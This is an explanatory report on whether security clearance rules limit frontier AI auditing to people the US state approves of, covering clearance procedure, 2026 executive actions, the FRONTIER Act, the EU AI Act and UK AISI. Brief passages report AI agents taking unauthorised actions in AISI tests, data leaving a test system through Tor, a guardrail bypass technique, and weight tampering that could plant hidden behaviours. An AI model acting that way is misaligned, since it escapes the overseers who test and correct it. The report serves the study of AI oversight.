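# Do security clearance requirements limit AI oversight to people the state approves of?

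## What a security clearance is and why it matters for AI oversight

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, which officials have marked secret because its release could damage national security. Governments built the system around soldiers, diplomats, intelligence staff and defence contractors. It now also affects people outside an AI developer who check its systems, practices or claims. These overseers may work for a government, an audit firm, a nonprofit or a university. Those who check a developer against a standard and report the result are called auditors. They are most concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

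Auditors can learn only so much from the products on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a deeper audit may require. Auditors may need the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. To find the worst a model could do, auditors may also need a version without its safety guardrails, sometimes before release. They may also need company records, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and accounts of how the company used its computing power. Some test results concern how much a model can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

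Nearly all the access an outside overseer might want to an AI model would also be useful to a thief. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and graded the dangers of each kind of access. They rated reading a model's weights as carrying a high risk of theft. They considered the ability to change the weights the most dangerous, because an intruder could plant a hidden behaviour that every later user inherits. Even questioning a model carries a medium risk of theft, since a rival can train an imitation on the answers. They call these grades indicative, and Google supported the work. Somebody has to decide which outsiders to trust with such access, and a government with a clearance system is an obvious candidate.

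### How a person gets and keeps a US clearance

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. The process begins when a federal agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, sponsors a person for work that requires access to secrets, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide from the research institute RAND. The sponsor usually makes a conditional job offer first.

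The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about their past. In April 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) began replacing three forms that had been in use for over 30 years with a single new one, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), a government progress report. The sponsoring agency checks the answers against credit, citizenship and police databases. At this stage it may grant an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time.

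Next, an investigator verifies the answers, gathers records and may interview the applicant, their references and other contacts. DCSA carries out about 95 percent of these investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An adjudicator, usually at the sponsoring agency, then decides the case by weighing the file against the adjudicative guidelines, 13 written criteria that apply across the government. Agencies can add their own requirements, such as a polygraph, and one may accept a risk that another refuses.

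*Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, sets the basic rules for security clearances. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Anyone they turn down can ordinarily get written reasons, reply, and appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold these steps by certifying that they would endanger national security, and the order states that its review provisions create no rights.

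A successful applicant signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing any classified information. Monitoring continues for as long as the clearance lasts. Automated checks cover foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal records, credit and several other categories, and the holder completes an updated questionnaire every five years. Holders must report certain changes in their lives and worrying behaviour by others. They also consent in writing to let investigators obtain their financial, credit and travel records on stated grounds, such as a suspected leak, while they have access and for three years afterwards.

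### Levels and need-to-know

Clearances have three levels, based on the harm to national security that officials would expect from a leak: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Some Top Secret holders also have access to "sensitive compartmented information", which agencies keep in separate closed systems.

To see a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know. Executive Order 12968 defines need-to-know narrowly. Someone already authorised to hold the information must determine that the person requires it for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". For AI oversight, this definition may matter as much as the background check. An auditor paid by a developer or a foundation performs no governmental function unless an agency adopts the work. The order allows this, since it covers consultants,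 contractors, grantees and anyone else who acts on an agency's behalf, but the agency has to want the auditor. A person who fails the background check can usually appeal, but an agency's finding that someone has no need for access is conclusive. An agency could therefore shut out a cleared critic without changing their clearance.

### Secrecy agreements and review of publications

The nondisclosure agreement still applies after the job ends. It does not cancel the right to report wrongdoing through lawful channels, but people who sign it may not know that. Wagner (2026), in *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, reported that an inspector general had found that agreements at the National Security Agency (NSA) left those rights out. The administration was then considering a standard agreement for the whole government.

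Many people who have held clearances must also show their writing to the government before they publish it. Under *ICD 711 Prepublication Reviews*, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, former officers should submit even a text they think is unclassified if an informed intelligence professional might reasonably disagree. Contributors to Just Security, an online forum on security law, judged this a major improvement. Many agencies had demanded far more. ODNI's own policy had covered anything meant for publication that discussed the office, the intelligence agencies or national security.

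Prepublication review can be slow, and some authors wait much longer than others. The CIA took a year on average to review a book, according to a draft inspector general's report cited by The Intercept (2019). The government reviewed Hillary Clinton's memoir in seven weeks and that of James Comey, the former FBI director, in eight, and emails showed superiors pressing reviewers to hurry. An audit report is much shorter than a memoir, and an auditor would need prepublication approval only under an agreement with an agency that requires it. But delay would hurt an auditor more. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so fast that findings can mislead within days or weeks.

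### Other checks that resemble a clearance

Vetting is a broader term than clearance and covers any check of a person's background before they get access. All US federal employees and contractors go through some form of it. A "suitability" or "fitness" check is used to judge whether a person's character and conduct fit them for government work, while a clearance check is used to judge whether they can protect secrets. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, also describe "public trust" posts, which carry heavy responsibility but involve no classified material. A government employee who tests unclassified AI models could in principle hold such a post without needing a clearance.

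Developers do their own vetting. The safeguards that Hurel and colleagues recommend include security screening of evaluators' staff, logged sessions, passwords that expire and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes tiered access. Generalist auditors would read policies and finance records. Only technical evaluators would reach the weights, and they would work in "clean rooms", closed environments with no outside network and no means of exporting data. These measures protect secrets without government vetting, but they leave the choice of checker largely to the company being examined. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful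 results, with the assessors' qualifications as one consideration.

Export law restricts access based on nationality and legal status rather than character. It can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Clearance rules are stricter and require citizenship, with narrow exceptions. A permanent resident who works at an American university can see export-controlled material and still be ineligible for a clearance.

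### When an AI auditor needs a clearance

Much of what an auditor sees is a trade secret, and a trade secret is not classified merely because it is dangerous. Under the classification rules in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, officials can classify information only if it was produced by or for the US government, or if the government owns or controls it. Weights that a company trained for its own business do not ordinarily meet that condition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides a separate legal basis for keeping nuclear weapons information secret, and a model's answers on nuclear technology may be legally protected too.

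A clearance becomes necessary when a law or contract requires it (a developer's work for a defence agency, for example), or when the test itself is classified. Classified testing could spread without much notice. A company owns the result when it measures how well its model plans a cyberattack, but officials may be able to classify the result if a government laboratory runs a similar test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* described a framework, drawn up in 2026 by an NSA-led group, for government access to models before release; the White House had decided to keep the framework secret. Such secrecy moves the work into agencies where clearances are routine, though it does not prove that every tester needs one.

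Advocates of private auditing mostly propose doing it without security clearances. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. For the two levels they recommend now or in the near term, they ask for expertise and independence, plus accreditation at the second. They mention clearances only at the fourth level, where audits would have to detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company or state. They write that nobody can yet carry out such audits, which "may require" clearances.

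### The case for clearing overseers

Foreign states have reason to steal AI secrets. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored actors among the main threats in every category of deliberate attack. They cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with economic espionage over information about the data centres where Google trains its models. They also cite Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, after which the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. Neither case involved an auditor stealing, and background checks do little to prevent carelessness. But the former Google employee had legitimate access, as an auditor would.

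Government investigators can also search law enforcement and counterterrorism databases that private firms cannot, and they keep checking people after access begins. A developer that gives its model weights to a small nonprofit has only references, contracts and its own impression of the staff.

A clearance also does not turn its holder into a loyalist. In June 2026 The Steady State, a group of more than 420 former senior security officials, including people from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department, told serving staff in *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification* that they have a duty to challenge improper classification. The group's members have left government, so they risk less than the staff they address, but they built their careers in the system that supposedly makes people deferential.

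### Selection, leverage and mismatch

The objection to clearances contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One concern is that clearance excludes people who should be overseers. Officials might refuse an activist, the citizenship rule might exclude a foreign scientist, and an academic critic might never apply. The remaining overseers would form a state-aligned pool, a group whose members need one government's approval and are therefore less likely to act against its wishes. A low refusal rate would not rule this out, because refusal records omit people who never found a sponsor.

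The leverage claim is that cleared overseers may soften what they report because the government can take away their access. The threat can work even if no one loses a clearance. In *The Censorship Machine*, Curlee (2026) argues that public retaliation and personal incentives have taught current and former public servants to stay silent. Harry Hannah, a 41-year intelligence veteran, learned only from a friend that the Director of National Intelligence had revoked his clearance in a social media post. In *Purged by Tweet* (2026), he writes that the purpose was to frighten those still serving. He is an injured party, and his account concerns government service, where having a career often depends on having a clearance, so an auditor with other clients might have less to fear.

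The mismatch claim is that clearance tests the wrong kind of trustworthiness, even if officials apply it fairly. The eligibility standard in Executive Order 12968 centres on loyalty to the United States and the ability to keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors who keep confidences, but they add deep technical skill, no direct financial stake in the company being assessed and freedom from political influence. A loyal and discreet citizen who owns shares in the developer could therefore qualify for clearance but not as an auditor, while a foreign academic with no ties to any AI company could qualify as an auditor but not for clearance.

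## What current AI oversight rules require of the people who check

In 2026 the White House and members of Congress produced several documents that affect who may examine frontier AI. None makes a security clearance a general requirement for auditing a developer. Officials can still influence who gets access by classifying a test, helping a company choose who sees a model early, or blocking people by nationality, as the Commerce Department did for 18 days in June. Europe and Britain have their own rules and testers, but most of the models they want to test are American.

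### Classified tests and trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which AI models with advanced cyber abilities count as "covered frontier models". The director consults other officials and relies on a classified benchmark, so the public cannot see the tests or the threshold. The law firm Cooley's commentary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

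Agencies share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outside researchers have no right to see them. Anyone who wanted to check whether the NSA had set the threshold sensibly would need a clearance, and an agency would have to agree that they had a need-to-know. Clearance requirements therefore already limit who can oversee the government's judgement about a model, but an auditor could still examine the company's own conduct without a clearance.

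The rest of the scheme is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model falls under the order, give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The benchmark and the framework were both due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Tech Policy Press reported that the White House decided to keep the framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sets clearance or citizenship terms for partners.

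Under the order, the partners' purpose is secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, which suggests banks, utilities and software firms more than auditors. Nothing in the order stops a developer from inviting an evaluator of its own choosing, and the order disclaims any power to license models. Still, a developer that has just agreed a list with the NSA might hesitate to add a nonprofit known for criticising the government, and outsiders would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

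The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, could bring government vetting into the companies. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help them protect their technology. The partnerships may include help with vetting personnel. The memorandum does not mention auditors, and no company has to join one.

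Such help would be valuable because government investigators can search records that a private firm cannot. But if a developer required visiting evaluators to pass a government check, an official could keep someone out by telling the company something unfavourable about them. Executive Order 12968 gives people seeking access to classified information the right to written reasons for a denial and to an appeal, but an evaluator looking at a company's trade secrets might have neither right.

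The memorandum also directs the government's personnel office to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on for national security problems. It sets no conditions for joining. It also orders standard methods for testing national security AI, "at appropriate classification levels". Reservists who worked on those tests would presumably need clearances. The reserve would then be a likely source of cleared AI evaluators, and an early place to check whether the pool of evaluators is aligned with the state.

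### The export order of June 2026

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off the two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everybody.

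Officials were worried about a way to bypass the guardrails on Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

The order had no connection with clearances, and in one respect it was cruder than a clearance rule because it did not consider the individual. Under the June letter, a British official with the UK government's highest level of vetting had the same status as an anonymous customer abroad. Accounts of the order differ on whom it covered. Mayer Brown describes a bar on foreign persons, a category that excludes permanent residents in export law, while Anthropic wrote of foreign nationals, which would normally include them.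 The difference could determine whether half of a university laboratory's research team had to stop work.

#### Did any outside evaluator lose access?

The clearest case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA was about to join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access. After the US shutdown order, ENISA was denied entry despite its invitation, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the earlier Mythos Preview.

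That preview had gone to roughly 200 organisations. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* concluded that the export rule, not merit, explained who kept access. EU officials negotiated with the White House, as The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. It was preparing Europe's defences, not auditing Anthropic, but an auditor employed by a European government would have met the same obstacle.

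The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is listed in Anthropic's statement among the groups that tested Fable's safeguards before launch, along with the US government and several private organisations. Under the order, AISI's foreign staff would have needed a licence to continue, but it is not established whether they had to stop. Britain asked for an exemption. A source close to the president told a newspaper there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

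The private evaluators lost access to the released versions of both models along with everyone else, and in their case the interruption had nothing to do with who they were.

#### The exemptions and the withdrawal

On 26 June, Commerce softened the order with a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. So a foreign engineer could use the model if her employer was on the approved list, whatever her own background. Mayer Brown notes that on the same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

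Four days later Commerce lifted the controls altogether. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the reversal as one of a series and notes that the ban had applied to cyber defenders from friendly countries. In a statement quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. His explanation implies that the department still believes it had the authority to act.

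Mayer Brown doubts that Commerce had this authority. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it accepted that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying code or technology. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

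Whether remote use of a model counts as an export matters a great deal to overseers, because many outside tests involve sending questions to a model over the internet. If it does count, Commerce can decide which foreign evaluators may test an American model without setting up a system for approving evaluators. An American university would also have to track which of its staff sent the questions. Companies that handle controlled technology have routines for this, but Anthropic evidently had none it could apply to a public product overnight.

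### Government testers and the White House

The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department called CAISI until 2026. In November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the report, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the change raised concerns about the centre's independence.

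An informal reporting line weakens one defence of government testing, that technical staff in a standards agency work at some distance from political decisions, though it is not evidence that anyone altered a test result. The executive order had already moved part of the work away from those staff by having the NSA decide which models count as covered. The standards agency, through the Commerce Secretary, is only one of several bodies to be consulted about the process.

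CAISSI also complicates the leverage claim because its staff are government employees. A superior who wanted a gentler report could reassign the work or hold back publication without touching anyone's clearance. Any effect clearances have on these overseers' independence is in addition to their ordinary dependence on their employer.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Private auditors have no such superior, and the administration has begun to encourage companies to use them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Each company is also to form an internal safety team by then, set minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027,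 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by that same January date.

The list of deadlines sets no qualifications for auditors, whether in clearance, citizenship, skill or financial independence. The pledges are voluntary, and auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the deadline by hiring either a demanding technical nonprofit or a consultancy that depends on the company for other business.

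So far, the accord creates more risk of dependence on the companies than on the state. The government's role is supervisory. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates. As director, he also sets clearance policy for the whole government. The task force might therefore come to prefer auditors who hold clearances, and a company eager to please it might hire them without being told to. There is no evidence yet that either has happened.

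### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would require outside checks and put a federal official in charge of licensing some of the people who carry them out. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. As of September, the bill was still in committee.

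The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check. The lighter one would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own published safety framework. The developer would choose the auditor, who would need relevant experience but no licence. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and payment could not depend on the findings.

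To protect national security or its trade secrets, the company could bar the auditor from taking notes or require them to read documents on site. The bill gives these rules only as examples, so the company could argue that a background check, or even a clearance, was another reasonable precaution.

#### Licensed verification organisations

The heavier check would apply to the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. IVOs would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, a broader question than whether it keeps its own promises. They would report at least every six months.

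An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would grant the licences. Before granting one, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The plan would describe the applicant's methods, subcontractors and staff's technical qualifications.

The bill does not require a clearance or American citizenship, so a nonprofit with foreign scientists on its staff could apply. But the Under Secretary could make any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system, and those might include a clearance requirement. The department would have to propose such a rule publicly and take comments before adopting it.

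The bill also sets conditions only on IVOs' independence from the AI industry, not from the government. An organisation that depended on Defense Department contracts and employed only former intelligence officers could meet them, provided it had no ties to AI companies. GAO's yearly study of the IVO market would likewise consider only independence from the industry. GAO would have to report on barriers to entry, which would include an onerous clearance rule, but nobody would be specifically required to examine whether IVOs were too close to the officials who license them.

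#### Could the licence make IVOs timid?

An IVO that lost its licence would also lose its place in the compulsory market and its protection from lawsuits over any later assessments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of several findings. Some are fairly concrete, such as a misleading plan or a loss of independence from the industry. Others leave more room for judgement, such as a finding that changes in technology have made the IVO's methods obsolete. Because the field moves so fast, an unfriendly official could make that finding against almost any IVO.

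One ground for revocation, however, would give an IVO a reason to put bad news in writing. The IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had ignored. The pressure to stay silent would be strongest where the bad news embarrassed the government itself, for instance by showing that Commerce had approved a useless testing method.

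The bill limits where that could happen, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. IVOs would therefore have no duty to assess the dangers of a lawful military use of a model, for example. That exclusion does more to keep overseers away from the state's own conduct than any likely vetting rule would.

#### Access and publication

Developers would have to give an IVO unredacted records, systems and staff time. They could set only security conditions that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill does not include national security here, though it accepts it as a reason for restricting the lighter kind of auditor. A developer would therefore have a weaker case for demanding that an IVO's staff hold clearances. If the developer did restrict access significantly, the IVO would have to describe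 the restriction in its report.

The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It could remove material on several grounds, including national security and cybersecurity, if it described what it had removed and why. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would decide the dispute. The IVO would have no right to challenge one, and a journalist could not get the full text from Commerce through a freedom of information request.

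Under the bill, state attorneys general would be the main check on the federal executive. Those who opted in would receive the reports and could sue a developer if the federal government did not act. But the bill would bar states from placing new catastrophic-risk auditing duties on developers, so California, for example, could not require a second auditor that Commerce had no part in approving. A developer could still bring one in voluntarily.

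#### Would it prevent another June?

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, including for particular categories of people, but it would add safeguards that Anthropic did not have in June. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a final one would need written findings and could be challenged in court. This process would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

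The bill's wording would give evaluators some protection. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so an order restricting only deployment would still allow evaluation. The Secretary could, however, cover evaluation by restricting development as well. An export order based on a different ground, such as the risk that a foreign army could get the model, might fall outside these limits. The June letter relied partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence.

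### The European Union and Britain

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly, with access that can extend to source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of a scientific panel set up under the Act.

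Those experts must be competent in AI, independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and able to work carefully and objectively. The Act calls for fair geographical representation on the panel, but the criteria do not include a security clearance. Like the FRONTIER Act, they require independence from industry but not from the public authority that appoints the experts. Experts would also have to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, so the Commission would largely control publication.

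The Commission could not enforce these articles until 2 August 2026, so it had no power to demand Mythos 5 during the June export order. Even now, a legal right to evaluate a model is less useful when another government can forbid the developer to provide it. If the US government issued a similar order today and the Commission asked for the model, the developer could not obey both. The EU could fine the company but could not authorise the export, which would need an American licence.

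Britain relies on companies to cooperate with AISI, which has no statutory power to make them hand over a model. Its access can still be deep. AISI describes itself as a trusted testing partner and says developers allow safety filters to be removed for its work. In a July 2026 test with filters removed, its security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then published an account of the incident.

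The institute vets its staff. In its 2025 job notices, it required a baseline check that included criminal records, and strongly preferred candidates who could pass the UK's counter-terrorist check. Some posts required further vetting. The institute also encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet the civil service's standard nationality requirements. This is much more flexible than the American citizenship rule for clearances, though the notices don't show how many foreigners were hired.

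AISI is willing to publish findings that embarrass the developers it depends on. In August 2026 its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Being state-employed and vetted did not stop the testers from disclosing this. But the findings embarrassed American companies, not the British government. Ministers are more guarded about the testing programme as a whole. When an MP asked which developers had provided models before release, the minister replied that the government gives no running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

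Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times report, comparable American organisations got early access, and UK officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. No export order was in force at the time. Anthropic has not explained the decision, and AISI had tested a new OpenAI model only days before the report appeared, so this one case may not reflect a policy.

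Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called it a worrying precedent and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If companies do start to favour American testers, they will be choosing between whole institutions, and a British scientist's personal trustworthiness will hardly matter.

### The arrangements compared

The table shows who controls each arrangement as of early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act rows describe a bill, and the export order is no longer in force.

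| Arrangement | Who picks the overseer | Clearance or citizenship rule | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director runs the decision on covered models; developers and officials choose early-access partners together | Classified benchmark, so its reviewers need clearances; terms for partners are secret | Agencies share results "as appropriate" |
| Memorandum 11, help with vetting | The company, with government help if it wants it | None stated for company evaluators | No rule stated |
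| Export order, 12–30 June 2026 | Commerce, through licences and exemptions | Foreign persons needed a licence; no clearance rule | No rule stated |
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department, as employer | Federal vetting; a clearance where the work is classified | The centre, under the department's control |
| White House accord | Each company | None in the published deadlines | No rule in the published deadlines |
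| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | The developer | None, but the developer may set security rules | The developer, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from bodies that Commerce has licensed | None in the bill; Commerce might add one by regulation | The developer, with redactions that Commerce can review |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | No clearance rule in the criteria for experts | Mainly the Commission, within confidentiality rules |
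| UK AISI | The UK government hires staff; developers decide whether to give access | Baseline check for all, more for some posts; flexible on nationality | AISI |

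## What the clearance criteria say about activists, critics, academics and foreign experts

If an agency or a cautious developer started asking auditors for clearances, officials would judge the auditors by the 13 guidelines in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as Directive 4. Officials already use these guidelines for soldiers and intelligence officers. The clearance rules exclude most foreign experts. They give officials wide discretion over people who have been arrested, have foreign colleagues or have leaked information, and they do not list lawful criticism of the government as a ground for refusal.

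Directive 4 took effect in June 2017, and officials were still using it in 2026. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, based its advice to applicants on the directive that year. The federal rules for contractors in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, still required it in July 2026. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists a 2020 revision to a related directive on polygraphs but none to Directive 4.

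The directive covers both access to classified information and "sensitive positions". These are posts, in or supporting an agency, whose holders could materially harm national security even if they never see a classified document. An agency could therefore assess a contractor who tests unclassified AI models against all 13 guidelines by designating the post as sensitive. Members of Congress and federal judges are exempt.

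### How officials weigh a case

Under the "whole-person concept", adjudicators weigh favourable and unfavourable information about an applicant's life to make what Directive 4 calls an "overall common sense judgment". For any troubling conduct they consider nine factors, including how serious and recent it was, the person's age at the time, the motive and the chance of a repeat. Walsh and colleagues tell applicants that no single issue is automatically disqualifying, but the directive allows officials to refuse someone under a single guideline, even without recent or repeated misconduct. An agency can stop investigating once it has reliable and serious adverse information.

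Executive Order 12968 requires an applicant's history to "affirmatively" indicate loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgement, so a clean record is not enough. Any doubt counts against the applicant, which is hardest on people whose supposed risk is difficult to disprove, such as a scientist with colleagues in China. The order also lets agencies consider "any matter" that relates to the decision, so officials can look beyond the usual concerns.

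Officials can grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring or restricted access. They can also attach a warning that repeating past conduct may lead to revocation. An overseer warned about a past protest would know from the first day that another protest could end their access.

### Allegiance, personal conduct and leaks

Guideline A concerns allegiance to the United States. Espionage, sabotage and terrorism raise a concern under it, as does "association or sympathy" with people or organisations that use violence, or any other illegal means, to influence federal, state or local government. Read literally, this covers someone who sympathises with a peaceful group that illegally blocks a road to press a state legislature to regulate AI. Adjudicators can discount involvement that was long ago, or that was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest. They can also discount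 it if the person did not know the group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them. These conditions do little to help someone who knew the aims and is still a member.

Guideline E, on personal conduct, is largely about honesty. Refusing to answer investigators' lawful questions will normally end an application. Deliberately leaving something off the form raises a concern of its own, so hiding an old arrest can do more damage than the arrest. It helps if the applicant corrects the omission before anyone confronts them, or if the misconduct was minor or long ago.

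Under the guideline, officials can also combine pieces of credible adverse information that no other guideline covers, if together they suggest poor judgement or unreliability. One listed example is "any disruptive, violent, or other inappropriate behavior". The directive does not define "disruptive", and a hostile official could apply the word to a heckler at a company's shareholder meeting.

Guideline K covers protected information, including a company's proprietary information as well as government secrets. Giving it to journalists or storing it on an unauthorised device raises a concern. Guideline E separately lists breaches of client confidentiality and of written promises that an employer required. A former employee of an AI developer who gave internal safety documents to the press could fall under all of these provisions.

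An adjudicator can excuse a leak that was accidental and promptly reported, that happened long ago, or that resulted from poor training. No mitigating condition covers a deliberate leak in the public interest. The adjudicator could consider the leaker's motive under "motivation", one of the nine general factors, but would decide how much it counted.

Security researchers have a similar problem with Guideline M, on the use of information technology. It lists unauthorised use of any computer system as a security concern and has no mitigating condition for good-faith research. Someone who broke a model's safeguards in breach of the developer's terms might need the official reviewing their case to understand that this is part of an AI evaluator's job.

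### Foreign influence and foreign preference

Under Guideline B, a foreign relative, friend or professional associate is a concern only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure, manipulation or exploitation. Directive 4 does not name any countries, but officials consider where the contact lives and whether that country is known to target Americans for sensitive information, so a co-author in Beijing will probably matter more than one in Toronto. Substantial foreign investments can raise the same concern. A conflict between the duty to protect sensitive technology and a desire to help foreigners by sharing it can also raise it, which might apply to a scientist who wants Chinese laboratories to have American safety techniques.

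Adjudicators can set aside a concern about foreign contacts if the contacts are casual and infrequent, or if the applicant's ties to the United States are so deep that they expect the applicant to resolve any conflict of interest in the country's favour. Reporting foreign contacts promptly also helps. But officials may rely on classified counterintelligence information, so an applicant might never see the main evidence against them.

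Guideline C concerns people who act as if they prefer another country to the United States. An American who holds a second citizenship can get a clearance unless officials have objective evidence of a conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment. The trade publication ClearanceJobs (2017) called the rewrite of this guideline the only major change in the new directive. The guideline still lists applying for another citizenship as a condition that could raise a concern, though it also states that applying is not disqualifying in itself.

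The clearance criteria also list working for a foreign government as a concern. An American who had spent two years testing models at Britain's AISI would have to explain a job that most people in the field would consider excellent preparation. Officials could accept it because Britain poses a low security risk, or because the applicant had permission for the work. Someone who had worked for a less friendly government would find it harder to get cleared.

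### Outside activities

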